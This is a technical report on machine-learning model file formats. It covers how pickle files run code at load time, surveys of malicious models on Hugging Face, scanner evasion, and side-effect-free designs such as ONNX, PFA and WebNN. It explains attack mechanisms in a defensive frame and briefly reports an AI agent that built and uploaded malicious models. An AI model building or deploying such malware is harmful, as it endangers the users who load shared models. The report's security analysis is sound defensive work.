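# Model file formats that cannot perform input or output

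## What a model file contains and why opening one can run code

A model file format is a convention for saving a trained machine-learning model to disk so that another program can rebuild and use it. Some formats let a file contain any program, including one that deletes documents or sends passwords over the internet, while others let a file describe only arithmetic on arrays of numbers. The difference matters because people often share models with strangers. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, counted 3,273,389 public model repositories (folders of files, usually one per model) on Hugging Face, the largest public hub for sharing models.

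### The parts of a shared model

Take a small network that guesses the species of an iris from four measurements of the flower. Its input x is a row of four numbers, and it computes

y = max(0, x·W1 + b1)·W2 + b2

W1 is a 4-by-8 table of numbers, b1 is a row of 8, W2 is an 8-by-3 table and b2 is a row of 3. The max step replaces every negative number with zero. The output y holds three scores, one per species, and the species with the highest score is the guess.

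Each of these arrays is a tensor, which means it holds numbers of a fixed type in a fixed shape. The weights are the tensors whose values are learned in training. Here they are W1, b1, W2 and b2, which hold 67 numbers in all, while a large language model's weights hold billions. The formula is the computation graph, a list of operators and the tensors that pass between them. An operator is one named step, and the iris network has five in a row: multiply, add, clip at zero, multiply, add.

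People who share a model usually also have to share its settings and its preprocessing. The settings record the layer sizes, the number type and the names of the three species, so that a program can print "versicolor" when the network produces a high second score. The preprocessing, without which the weights are useless, turns raw measurements into the tensor that the graph expects. For the iris network, it subtracts the average of the training flowers and divides by their spread. A language model's preprocessing handles text, and part of it can be a small program. For example, files in GGUF, a format for running language models on one's own computer, carry a chat template, which is a program that rewrites the conversation into the exact text the model reads.

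On the receiving side, the loader reads the file and builds the model in memory, and the runtime executes the operators. The host program, perhaps a botanist's phone app, loads the model, feeds it measurements and shows the answer. Loader and runtime often come in one package, such as PyTorch, a widely used Python framework for machine learning. Unless someone takes precautions, all of this software runs with the user's own permissions, so it can read or delete whatever the user can.

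*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares the formats of five popular frameworks by whether the file alone is enough to restore the model and whether it describes the model as data or as code objects. If a file contains only the 67 weights, the recipient has to find the formula elsewhere. A file that restores everything in one call is more convenient, but its loader has to carry out many more instructions from the file. Python's pickle format gives the file the most control over what the loader does.

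### How pickle rebuilds an object

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects, and PyTorch adopted it for saving models. It can save almost any object, including types its designers had never heard of. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions for rebuilding the saved object. The loader is a small interpreter that follows these instructions one by one and keeps intermediate results on a stack, a pile where each instruction adds to the top or takes from it. For the tensor W1, the instructions are roughly as follows.

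1. Two instructions put text on the stack: the name of a module (a Python library) and the name of a function inside it, say PyTorch's function for rebuilding a tensor.
2. An import instruction takes both names off, has Python load the module, and puts the function itself on the stack.
3. More instructions add the function's arguments: the shape 4 by 8, the number type, and the place where the 32 numbers sit.
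4. The instruction REDUCE takes the function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function, and puts back whatever it returns. Here that is the finished tensor.
5. Further instructions fit the tensor into the model object. STOP ends the recipe, and the object on top of the stack goes to the host program.

The loader makes the call in step 4 to restore an object. The author of the object's Python type can attach a method, `__reduce__`, that names the function to call and its arguments when the object is saved. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a library whose tensor type registers a function that reads weights from a file. A loader that refused all such calls would fail on most real models.

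However, the format does not limit step 1 to functions related to models. According to the documentation of Python's *pickle* module, the loader by default imports any class or function named in the data. Python's standard library has functions that delete files, open network connections and pass commands to the operating system. An attacker can put the name of one of these where the tensor-rebuilding function's name would go and supply the arguments, and REDUCE will call it in the same way.

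Pickle stores functions by name, without their code, so an attacker can call only functions the victim already has installed. This gives very little protection. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* points out that Python has built-in functions that run source code passed to them as text, so the attacker can supply a program as an argument. The call happens during loading, before the host program has received anything it could inspect. The rest of the file can then load normally, leaving the victim with a working iris classifier and no sign that anything went wrong.

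Security researchers have publicised this since 2011, but pickle is still widely used. Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 929 of 10,023 similarly popular repositories, or 9.3%, but covered only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Because the first figure includes years of older models, the two can't be used to measure how fast pickle is disappearing, but they do suggest that developers of new models mostly choose other formats. The most popular pickle-based model in the newer sample still had 7.2 million downloads a month.

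### Who attacks, and at what moment

The threat model used throughout is narrow. The attacker controls the file and nothing else. The victim gets the file from a public hub or by private message, loads it with genuine, unmodified software, and may then run it on some inputs. Digregorio and colleagues work with nearly the same assumptions in their 2025 study: the attacker has no prior access to the victim's machine and cannot change its settings. What the attacker wants is arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any program with the victim's permissions, or failing that some smaller piece of I/O, such as reading one private file and sending it away. (I/O here means input and output beyond the tensors that go into the model and come back: files, network, processes, devices.)

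A model file can do harm at loading or at inference, when the runtime applies the graph to an input, and a safe format has to prevent both. A malicious pickle file does its damage at loading, even if the victim never runs the model. Harm at inference comes from the graph's operators. If a graph language includes an operator that writes to disk, a model can load harmlessly and then overwrite a file the first time someone runs it. In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) reproduced eight published vulnerabilities in PyTorch and in Keras, another framework. Seven took effect at loading and one at inference. They also reproduced four attacks on TensorFlow models that take effect only at inference.

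To catch such attacks, they built a tool that monitors system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to do things like open a file or a connection. The tool compares those requests with a list of the calls a benign model makes in the same phase. The lists were short, with between 4 and 21 entries for each combination of framework and phase. The overhead of monitoring inference hardly depended on the size of the model, because matrix operations, such as multiplying x by W1, make no system calls.

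### How common malicious files are

Several groups have independently found malicious models on public hubs. In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) monitored more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets on a copy of Hugging Face for over three months. They found 91 malicious models and 9 malicious scripts for loading datasets. Some opened a reverse shell, a connection that gives the attacker a command line on the victim's machine, and others stole passwords from the browser. JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) reports 495 malicious models with live payloads. JFrog sells security software and so benefits from a large number, but 495 is still small compared with the 1.4 million new models that appeared on Hugging Face in 2025.

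Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports a much bigger figure. By 1 April 2025 the company, which scans files for Hugging Face, had found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, out of 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories. One model can have many issues (the average is about seven), and Protect AI deliberately flags the ability to run code "regardless of intent", so the count is better evidence of exposure than of attacks. It gives an idea of how many files are safe only if the people who made them are honest.

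Scanners can flag models that are harmless. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of the popular models in Qin and colleagues' sample "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 by hand and found no malicious behaviour. Most were variants of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models, which use a general-purpose Python function to rebuild the model. In a wider set, PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face runs on pickle files, flagged 177 of 697 benign models.

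The closest thing to a base rate comes from a 2026 study by Digregorio and colleagues, who used a tool to monitor 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files as they loaded. All the files came from repositories last updated in 2025. The tool flagged 23, or about one in 3,400, and manual inspection confirmed that all 23 were malicious. The true rate may well be higher, because the researchers skipped files above 16 GiB, set aside nearly 11,000 that needed extra libraries, monitored only loading, and could not count malware that the hub had already removed. The rate per file is also a poor measure of how many people are affected, since a single malicious model can be downloaded thousands of times, while most uploads are hardly downloaded at all.

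In a case from November 2026, JFrog found fake models, uploaded by an AI agent, that used a settings file rather than the weights to point to the attacker's Python code. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), that code ran before the loader read any weights, if the user had switched on the option that permits code from the repository. One of the models had no weights. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

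In the other case, Düzgün scanned every public model repository on the hub and found five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads between them. None of them ran code when loaded. In the largest campaign, the attacker appended a remote-control program for Windows after the last tensor, where loaders never read. The attacker later rewrote the chat template so that the model would begin its answers with a command that unpacks and starts the program. The user still had to copy and run the command, which puts the attack outside the threat model above. But the attacker supplied the chat template along with everything else, and a format that protects only the weights would not have blocked it.

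### Three ways to respond

Users can scan a file before loading it. Most scanners compare the names of the functions in a pickle with either a block-list of forbidden functions or an allow-list of the only functions permitted. Block-lists can miss attacks. Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners, one by calling functions the scanners did not know and the other by reaching a forbidden function indirectly. Allow-lists can flag harmless models. Fickling, a scanner with a very short allow-list, flagged 99.6% of the harmless models that Qin and colleagues gave it. Their own scanner, DITTO, follows the pickle's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, and uses a language model to judge what each suspicious call is for. It caught all 92 malicious models in their test and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. That is a large improvement,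 but the user's safety then depends on the language model judging intent correctly, and attackers can study that model. Scanners have also missed attacks in formats that look much safer than pickle.

One can instead run the loader and the model in a sandbox, where the operating system blocks access to files and the network.

Another approach is to restrict the file's language so that it cannot express a harmful request. PyTorch partly does this with a restricted pickle loader, the default since version 2.6, which calls only functions on a short allow-list. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 219 (15.4%) contained a model that this loader rejects. The maintainers of at least one library, flair, reacted by turning the restriction off. A stricter design removes function names from the file and leaves a graph of operators that can only turn tensors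 into other tensors. The iris network would still work under this design because all five of its operators are of this kind. The rest of this report covers formats built on this restriction.

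## What "no side effects" means and why it would stop a model from doing I/O

A computation is side-effect-free if its result depends only on its declared inputs and running it has no effect other than returning that result. This definition restricts both reading and writing, though programmers often use the term only for writing. Sălcianu and Rinard's *Purity and Side Effect Analysis for Java Programs* calls a Java method pure if it does not change any memory location that existed before the call. A method that looks up a password in the computer's settings and returns it would pass that test. OpenJML, a tool that checks Java programs against written specifications, has a stricter rule for methods used in those specifications: they also may not depend on the system clock, environment variables or random events. Models need the stricter rule because malicious code in a model has to read a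 file before it can send the contents anywhere.

A model format is side-effect-free if, for every file the loader accepts, there is a mathematical function f from tensors to tensors such that loading the file and running it on inputs x returns f(x) and does nothing else. The definition allows the computer to use time and memory and the host program to open the model file, but it rules out any I/O specified by the file's contents.

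A ban on side effects is stricter than a user worried about theft strictly needs. For example, a model that counts in memory how often it has run has a side effect but performs no I/O. But any I/O either reads something undeclared or changes something outside the model, so a format without side effects allows none.

### The argument in five premises

ONNX, an open format for exchanging models between frameworks, has a specification that describes a graph as a "side-effect-free computation". The designers of ONNX can't make this true just by writing it down. The conclusion that no file in a format can cause I/O needs five premises:

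1. The file can name only operators from a fixed set, and the loader rejects a file that names any other.
2. Each operator in the set turns tensors into tensors and does nothing else.
3. Connecting such operators in a graph gives no access that the single operators lack.
4. The loader only parses. It turns bytes into a graph and takes no other action that the file selects.
5. The runtime implements the operators correctly.

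The first three concern the language, so a reader can in principle settle them once from the specification. The last two concern the software that opens the files, and may be true of one program but not another.

Real formats break most of these premises, though none breaks the third, which is a theorem. Keras and skops (a format for models from the scikit-learn library) describe a model in readable text that can name Python classes and functions, so their set of operators isn't fixed. TensorFlow's SavedModel has operators that do more than turn tensors into tensors. Zhu and others, cited by Digregorio and colleagues, showed that TensorFlow's functions can reach files and the network during inference. ONNX breaks the fourth premise, because a model file can name a second file for the loader to open. The fifth fails when a runtime has a memory bug, a harm that remains even in a well-designed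 format.

The second premise is harder to check than it looks. *Revealing Compiler-Platform Interaction Issues in Deep Learning Pipelines through Cross-Layer Constraints* (2026) extracts machine-readable rules from the ONNX operator documentation and uses the operator Abs as its example. The documentation for Abs lists one input tensor, one output tensor, the formula y = |x| and twelve permitted number types, but doesn't mention disks or networks. A reader can only infer that Abs accesses neither, though that inference is surely right for Abs.

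An operator set can be very small. *H-CRSPV* (2026) defines a graph language for checking releases of large language models. The language has three families of nodes: weighted sums of tensors, local operations such as scaling and rounding, and reorderings. Its production version excludes unknown operators. The language strictly satisfies the first premise, although it wasn't designed to block I/O.

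### Why combining operators gives no new access

The proof depends on three rules in the ONNX specification. The graph must have no cycles, the file must list each node after any nodes whose outputs it uses, and every node output must have a unique name. The runtime can therefore go through the list once, and each node's inputs will already exist when it reaches that node.

We can prove by induction that after the first k nodes have run, the runtime has produced only tensors that depend solely on the graph's inputs and weights, and has not read or changed anything outside the runtime. This is trivial for k = 0, since only the inputs and weights exist. Suppose it holds for k nodes. Node k + 1 takes its inputs from the graph's inputs, the weights or earlier outputs, which are all tensors that depend only on the graph's inputs and weights. Its operator belongs to the fixed set by the first premise,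 so by the second premise it returns tensors determined by its inputs and does nothing else. The claim therefore holds for k + 1 nodes, and so for the whole graph.

Some ONNX operators contain a smaller graph, for example the body of a loop. The proof then applies to the inner graph first, and the outer graph can treat it as a single operator. Each pass through a harmless body is harmless, however many passes there are. (A loop that never ends is a separate problem.)

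The theorem restricts what a graph can access but doesn't limit what it can calculate. Multiplication, addition and clipping at zero can together recognise a face, though none of them can do so alone. They can also output numbers that would be a working virus if somebody saved them to disk as a program and ran it, but the graph can't do either of those steps itself.

In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) give graphs this kind of meaning in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Each operator has a signature that lists the shapes of its input and output tensors, and its meaning is a function between tensors of those shapes. The meaning of a graph is the function computed by evaluating its nodes in order. This function is deterministic and total, which means that it has a value for every input of the right shape. Storing each intermediate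 value under its own name lets them reason by induction over the list of nodes.

### A three-node graph, checked and evaluated

A format might have only three operators: MatMul, Add and Relu (the clipping at zero in the iris network). Suppose a file in this format describes y = relu(Wx + b), where x is a column of numbers. The rows of W are (1, −2) and (3, 1), b is (1, −4), and the host program supplies x = (1, 2).

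| Node | Operator in the set? | Inputs defined earlier? | Shapes | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = MatMul(W, x) | yes | yes: W, x | 2×2 and 2 give 2 | (−3, 5) |
| q = Add(p, b) | yes | yes: p, b | 2 and 2 give 2 | (−2, 1) |
| y = Relu(q) | yes | yes: q | 2 gives 2 | (0, 1) |

The first entry of p is 1·1 + (−2)·2 = −3 and the second is 3·1 + 1·2 = 5. Adding b gives −2 and 1, and Relu turns the −2 into 0. The checker fills in the middle three columns before the runtime calculates anything. It needs the shape of x but not its values, so one check covers every input of that shape.

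TorchLean's *GraphSpec*, a language for writing such models, puts the same information in the graph's type. For this graph, the type would list a 2-by-2 matrix and a length-2 vector as weights, a length-2 vector as input and another as output. The type has no place to list a file or a network connection.

Suppose an attacker adds a fourth node, z = ReadFile("passwords.txt"). The checker doesn't find ReadFile among its three allowed names, so it rejects the whole file before computing anything. Unlike a pickle scanner, it doesn't have to judge what the node is for.

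The attacker can try to get around this by passing the file name to Relu, but Relu accepts only numbers. Encoding the file name's letters as numbers in a tensor would pass the checker, but Relu would return the same numbers, since no operator in the set treats its input as a name. The attacker might also define ReadFile inside the model, but ONNX lets a file define functions only as graphs of other operators, so the definition would need an existing operator that reads files. An ONNX model can also declare that it uses an additional operator set, which a runtime must either support or reject. Whether the runtime accepts ReadFile then depends on what the user has installed, so the first premise no longer holds for the format alone.

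### How much of the argument has a formal proof

ONNX, the most widely used graph format, has no formal semantics (Roy, Antony and colleagues, *VNN-LIB 2.0*, 2026), which means there is no mathematically precise account of what every model computes. A working group formed in 2024 to write one for a subset of ONNX, but it had announced no release date by 2026. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), a paper on aircraft software, relies on this group to make the operators' meaning precise. Until the group finishes, the second premise rests on documentation in ordinary prose.

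Roy and colleagues wanted to state properties of ONNX models without waiting, so they listed what any format would have to supply. One requirement is a mapping from each node output in each model to the exact mathematical function that computes it. An operator that read a file could not meet this requirement, because its output could change when somebody edited the file. Roy and colleagues checked the consistency of their standard in Agda, another proof language.

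However, an operator could match its mathematical function perfectly and still write data. Add, for example, could return the correct sum and also copy it to a log. TorchLean has the same gap when, for speed, it hands operators to native code written in C and CUDA (a language for graphics processors), which Lean does not verify. George and colleagues require this code's result to approximately equal the specified result, and where they have tested this without proving it, they record it as an assumption. This condition covers only the returned numbers, so someone who wants to know that the native code does nothing else has to inspect it or run it in a sandbox.

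### Where the design comes from

Limiting a language's power can be an advantage. *The Rule of Least Power* (Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn, 2006) is a well-known statement of this idea from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the Web. It advises people who publish on the Web to use the least powerful language that suits the purpose. A Turing-complete language can express any computation, but one typically can't tell what a program written in it will do without running it. The document compares weather data published in a simple descriptive format, which anyone can tabulate, average or plot, with the same data inside a Java program, which a search engine might not recognise as about weather.

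"The Rule of Least Power" is mainly about making information reusable. When someone on a W3C mailing list said that it was not meant as a broad design principle, Mendelsohn replied that this was exactly right. It covers security in one paragraph, which describes less powerful languages as "usually easier to secure". The rule explains why a checker can determine so much by reading a graph, but a less powerful language can still reach outside systems. HTML is one of the paper's examples of least power, and an HTML page with an image tag will make the reader's browser contact whatever server the page's author chose.

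In capability security, a capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) contrasts this with ambient authority, which a program exercises without selecting it. Its example is the Unix function open(), whose caller supplies a file name but no credentials. An operator that took a file name would work the same way and would give the model all of the user's rights. Tensors carry no rights, so a graph that handles only tensors begins with no access and can't acquire any. More generally, the paper states that a group of objects can't leak authority if no chain of references connects it to the rest of the system.

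*Joe-E* (Mettler, Wagner and Close, 2010) is a restricted version of Java built on this principle, and one of its examples closely resembles a downloaded model. A picture viewer accepts plugins from strangers for new image formats. Each plugin receives an array of bytes, returns a bitmap, and cannot hold any changeable data. At worst, it can decode its own picture wrongly, but it cannot affect the user's files or other pictures.

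To achieve this, they had to review Java's standard library and permit only the methods that give no access beyond what the caller already holds. They call this taming and consider its difficulty a substantial weakness of their approach. A security review of E, an earlier language of the same kind, had found several unsafe methods that its designers had allowed by mistake. The designer of an operator set has to do the same kind of review. A short list of arithmetic operators is much easier to review than Java's library, but the second premise still depends on the reviewer making no mistakes.

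The fourth premise, about the loader, draws on language-theoretic security, or LangSec. In *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) treat each input format as a formal language and argue that the code that reads it should accept all valid inputs and reject everything else. They also argue that computing power is a privilege designers should grant sparingly, which they summarize as "Starve the Turing beast", and they cite the W3C's rule.

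*The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, traces bugs in input handling to two patterns, either of which could defeat the checker for the relu graph. In the first, the program assumes more about its input than it has checked. The file gives W's shape as 2 by 2, so four numbers should follow. If there are fewer, a loader that doesn't count them may read past the end of the data. In the second, two components interpret the same input differently. If the checker and the runtime have separate parsers, an attacker can look for a file in which the checker finds Relu and the runtime finds something else.

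### Four properties that are not the same thing

A format isn't safe just because it stores data instead of code, though people often assume it is. Keras text files, for example, can lead the loader to run Python. Sergey Bratus, one of the LangSec researchers, told the security news site Dark Reading that code which handles complex data is in effect a virtual machine, with the data as its program. Code can also be free of side effects, as in the Joe-E image plugin, which is ordinary Java code. PFA, a language for models maintained by the Data Mining Group (DMG), has control structures like those of a programming language, but its models can't reach their environment, according to DMG's *What is PFA for?*

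Memory safety guarantees that a program can't read or write memory outside the objects it legitimately holds. Java is memory-safe, but Mettler and colleagues point out that its standard library lets any code write to any file the Java process can write to. TorchLean's graph language has no operator for I/O, but when a graph runs on native C code, the language doesn't prevent memory errors, which an attacker may be able to use to run arbitrary code.

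Guaranteed termination is also different from having no side effects. An HTML page without scripts can't loop forever, but its image tag still contacts a server. Conversely, Mettler and colleagues' image plugin in Joe-E can't open any files, but it can run forever. They deliberately put no limit on computation because they thought it too difficult to stop code from using up processor time or memory.

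A sandbox blocks a forbidden request when a program makes it, whereas a side-effect-free format gives the model no way to make one. Digregorio and colleagues report that Kaggle, a data-science platform that hosts models, relies mainly on the isolation of its cloud notebooks. A pickle file loaded there can still run any program inside the notebook. The relu graph needs no sandbox to keep it away from the user's files, as long as the loader and runtime work correctly. If they don't, a sandbox can still contain the damage. Using both is therefore sensible, although a sandbox has to allow whatever access the host program needs, and a compromised model can use that access too.

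### Hard cases

The ONNX specification calls an inference model a stateless function, except possibly for the state used to generate random numbers. An operator that draws fresh random numbers can give different results for the same input, so it doesn't meet the definition, although it gives an attacker no access to anything. The host program can make the results repeatable by supplying the seed, the number from which the generator starts, as an input. Graphics processors can cause smaller differences. George and colleagues note that parallel hardware may add numbers in a varying order, which can change the last digits of a sum because of rounding. A practical definition has to tolerate these differences, since they aren't a good reason to reject a format.

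A model that remembers earlier inputs fails the definition of "no side effects" even if it never performs I/O. If one host program serves many people, such a model could copy one person's text into another person's answer. This is why Joe-E plugins can't hold changeable data. A language model needs to keep intermediate results for the earlier part of a conversation, but it can return them as an extra output tensor, which the host program passes back in at the next call. The host program then controls which user's data goes into each call.

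*Printing for debugging.* A print operator writes to a screen or a log file, which is I/O, so a strict format has to exclude it. An attacker could use it to fill the disk or to put private inputs in a log that other people can read. In a capability language, the programmer could give the model an append-only log object, but writing to it would still be I/O. It is simpler to make the intermediate tensor an output and let the host program print it. In the relu graph, declaring q as a second output would let the host print its value, (−2, 1).

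Large ONNX models can keep their weights in a separate file, which the model file identifies by a path relative to its own location. The graph is still side-effect-free, but loading it is not, because the loader opens a file that the attacker has named. Even permission to use one file can lead to wider access. Mettler and colleagues found that Java's file object has a method for getting the parent directory, so code with access to one file could reach the whole file system. They removed the method from Joe-E. The host program can avoid the problem in a model loader by choosing and opening both files itself and passing in their contents.

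An ONNX training model has three methods: one sets the initial weights, one updates them from a batch of examples, and one runs inference. The specification describes only the inference method as side-effect-free. But a training step can also be side-effect-free if it is a function that takes the old weights and the examples and returns new weights, leaving the old ones unchanged. TorchLean's update rule has this form, and it also takes as input any other values the training method must remember. The host program then decides whether to replace the old weights and whether to save the new ones to disk.

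## Model languages designed for authors who are not trusted: PFA and WebNN

PFA and WebNN are meant to keep a model harmless even if its author is careless or hostile. PFA, the Portable Format for Analytics, is for organisations in which data analysts write models and engineers run them inside systems that have to keep working. WebNN, the Web Neural Network API, is for browsers, which run code from whatever website the user visits. Neither language has an operator that opens a file or a network connection. However, a PFA document can make its loader fetch data from an address the author chooses, and WebNN passes graphs from untrusted authors to complicated native code.

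### What a PFA document contains

*Deploying analytics with the portable format for analytics (PFA)* (Pivarski, Bennett and Grossman, 2016) presented PFA as a language for moving a model from the program that produced it to another that uses it. A PFA document is a text file in JSON, a common notation for nested lists and labelled values. The document below rescales a flower's petal length, one step of the iris network's preprocessing.

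```json
{"input": "double",
 "output": "double",
 "cells": {"mean":   {"type": "double", "init": 3.8},
           "spread": {"type": "double", "init": 1.8}},
 "fcns": {"scale": {"params": [{"x": "double"}, {"m": "double"}, {"s": "double"}],
                    "ret": "double",
                    "do": {"/": [{"-": ["x", "m"]}, "s"]}}},
 "action": {"u.scale": ["input", {"cell": "mean"}, {"cell": "spread"}]}}
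```

The Data Mining Group's *Document structure* requires every document to have an `input`, an `output` and an `action`. The first two give the data types, which here are both decimal numbers ("double"). The action is the calculation for each input. In this document it calls `scale`, a function defined under `fcns` that subtracts the mean and divides by the spread. The mean and spread are stored in cells, which are named values that last from one call to the next. A petal 5.6 cm long gives (5.6 − 3.8) / 1.8 = 1.

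The host program controls execution. It loads the document, fills the cells and runs a `begin` routine if there is one. It then runs the action once for each item in a stream of data, and if the stream ends it runs an `end` routine. A model can also use pools, which are like cells except that the model can add and delete entries as it runs. The Data Mining Group gives the example of a table of word counts that gains an entry for each new word.

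A PFA expression can state a value, look up a name, call a function or use one of a fixed list of special forms, such as reading a cell. The functions come either from PFA's built-in library or from the document's own `fcns`, whose bodies contain only the same kinds of expression. The set of basic operations is therefore fixed, as the first premise of the argument for side-effect-free formats requires. A document can't replace a library function with its own version, because calls to its own functions always begin with "u.".

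A PFA model can send out information in two ways besides its normal result. It can write values to a log for debugging, but the host has complete control over the log and may ignore it. It can also fail. For example, if an action tries to read the thirteenth item of a twelve-item list, the calculation stops and the host receives an error message. PFA has no instruction for catching such errors, so a document can't prevent them from reaching the host.

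### The case for fewer security reviews

Pipeline systems such as Hadoop and Storm pass large amounts of data through functions that analysts write. Those functions are usually ordinary code with access to the operating system, remote files and the network, although, as DMG puts it, "all they should do is math". If the functions are PFA documents, the pipeline can treat them as configuration files. Analysts can then change their models as often as they like, and the security team only needs to review changes to the pipeline. This could save a lot of work, because models usually change more often than the software around them.

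PMML, the Predictive Model Markup Language, is an older format from the same group, and it already kept arbitrary code out of model files. It standardises several common kinds of model, and the author chooses one and supplies tables of parameters for it. Even a modest extension needs a new version of PMML, which can take years to agree on. PFA authors can build a new kind of model themselves from control structures and small library functions, some of which accept other functions as arguments. DMG fairly describes PFA as more flexible than PMML and safer than custom code. Its claim that PFA is the most flexible way to describe a model that can't break the pipeline is doubtful, because a general-purpose language with every I/O function removed would be at least as flexible.

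The argument about security reviews has a more serious gap, because the starting value of a cell or pool can come from a URL instead of the document itself. The Data Mining Group (DMG) explicitly includes URLs for local files. An attacker could name a private settings file as a cell's starting value, and the model's action could then return the file's contents as its output. DMG's claim that a PFA engine can't access its environment may still be true of the running model, but the fourth premise fails because the loader has already opened a file that the attacker chose.

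The attacker can read a file only if it is in JSON or Avro (the data format from which PFA takes its types) and matches the type that the document declares for the cell. The URL is a fixed string, so the model can't put stolen data into a later request, and the attacker gets the data only by seeing the model's outputs. Still, a request to an address inside a company's network might reach a system that outsiders can't. A host can prevent this by refusing any document whose cells or pools take their values from outside, and a security team that relies on DMG's argument should check that its host does so.

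Cells also let a model pass one user's data to another, which is a risk with any model that remembers earlier inputs. One of the Data Mining Group's sample documents adds each string it receives to a list and returns the whole list. The host could run a separate copy for each user, but a document can mark a cell as shared, so that all copies made from the file use the same value. A host with several users would also have to refuse shared cells.

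PFA does little to limit running time. Its control structures, and functions that call other functions, let a short document describe a very long calculation. The sample document sets the "timeout" option to 1000, but options are part of the document, so a hostile author can omit it or set it very high. The host may override or ignore any option. In practice, the host therefore has to impose its own time limit.

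In 2016, Pivarski and colleagues described two implementations of a PFA engine called Hadrian, one in Scala and one in Python, and four case studies, two of which were already in operation at client sites. This is good evidence that PFA could work in production, but very weak evidence about how widely organisations adopted it. PFA appealed to those that did because it avoided the problems of custom formats. According to DMG, a company with a model in a custom format has to install the analyst's tools on its production machines, simplify the model, or rewrite it by hand and spend weeks tracking down small numerical errors.

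### How a web page builds and runs a WebNN graph

WebNN is a draft standard, and W3C's *Web Neural Network API* (2026) is the version of 13 August 2026. It defines a set of functions that a web page's JavaScript can call, and no file format. The page first asks the browser for a builder object and then calls one of its functions for each operator. The relu graph from the previous section, with its inputs written as columns, looks like this:

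```js
const column = {dataType: 'float32', shape: [2, 1]};
const square = {dataType: 'float32', shape: [2, 2]};
const W = builder.constant(square, new Float32Array([1, -2, 3, 1]));
const b = builder.constant(column, new Float32Array([1, -4]));
const x = builder.input('x', column);
const y = builder.relu(builder.add(builder.matmul(W, x), b));
const graph = await builder.build({'y': y});
```

The call to `matmul` records a node in the graph, without doing the multiplication, and returns a placeholder for the node's future output, which `add` then takes as an input. As W3C puts it, the builder "doesn't execute anything, only constructs data". The last line has the browser compile the graph into a form that the processor can run quickly, and the page can't change the graph after that. To run the graph, the page writes (1, 2) into a tensor for x, creates an empty tensor for y, and passes both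 to the `dispatch` function. It can then read the result, (0, 1).

Each placeholder has a number type and a shape, so the browser can work out the shape of every intermediate tensor while the page is still building the graph. The shapes can't change once the graph has compiled. When the page calls `dispatch`, the browser checks that the tensors have the names, types and shapes that the graph requires, and that no tensor appears twice among the inputs and outputs. It also checks the size of the data whenever the page copies numbers into a tensor. The iris network's W1 holds 4 × 8 numbers of 4 bytes each, so the browser would refuse anything other than 128 bytes.

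Fixed shapes don't prevent every out-of-bounds read. The operator `gather` picks entries from one tensor at positions listed in another, and those positions may be known only when the graph runs. If a table has ten rows and the list includes row 5,000, the code that implements `gather` must detect the error. W3C makes the browser responsible for such checks.

The browser must also prevent the data from changing after the check. Web pages can run several threads that share memory, so one thread could start a calculation while another overwrites the weights. A native library may have optimised the calculation on the assumption that the weights never change, and W3C warns that breaking this assumption would cause undefined behaviour, which can include memory corruption. The browser therefore copies the page's data or takes it over, so that the page cannot access the memory that the calculation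 uses. W3C suggests that browsers also consider keeping constant data in a separate process.

The August draft lists about 95 operators. None of them takes a file name or a web address, and none provides loops or branches. The closest thing to a branch is `where`, which chooses between two tensors entry by entry. The operators for recurrent networks repeat a step, but only over a sequence whose length is part of the input's shape. A page can also attach a free-text label to each operator in the graph for use in error messages. These labels can contain invisible characters that reverse the order of the text on screen, so W3C advises browsers to filter labels before showing them.

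WebNN defines its high-level operators in terms of smaller ones. For example, `softsign` computes x / (1 + |x|), which a browser can also compute with `abs`, `add` and `div`. If the native code for a high-level operator turns out to have a security hole, the browser can stop using it and combine the smaller operators instead, which is usually slower but doesn't break any websites.

The working group has considered reducing the number of native operators. W3C's *WebML WG Teleconference* (2026) records a meeting on 12 March at which Markus Tavenrath, who implemented WebNN in Rust, proposed building complex operators from reusable subgraphs. The group's list had 26 operators that a browser can emulate this way. The proposal's stated purpose was to save implementers work, but fewer native operators would also mean less code to secure. Ningxin Hu, one of the specification's editors, replied that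 the group had added the high-level operators for performance, and asked for measurements before it removed any. Nobody wanted to remove operators before subgraphs were available.

### Is WebNN a scripting language?

In *General Security Questions*, quidity (2021), a security reviewer for Google Chrome, disagreed with the group's own security assessment. The reviewer thought WebNN introduced a new scripting language. A page builds a program in this language using JavaScript, and several interpreters execute it, one for each kind of processor. The reviewer thought the operations were so complex that errors leading to out-of-bounds access (reading or writing memory outside a tensor) were likely, and that a malicious site would have a lot of control over them. The reviewer was particularly worried about operators that change a tensor's shape partway through a calculation, because a later operator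 might rely on the old shape and skip a check.

The working group replied in January 2022. It accepted the concern about out-of-bounds access and promised to add tests and review each operator. It rejected the description of WebNN as a scripting language and asked which parts of the design the reviewer meant. The reviewer answered that the browser compiles the network into a program that the attacker entirely controls. Such a program is less powerful than JavaScript, but probably powerful enough to make some exploits easier. The reviewer asked the group to implement WebNN carefully and not to give pages too much control over the order in which operations run. In March 2022, after the group had rewritten its security section, the reviewer saw nothing more to do.

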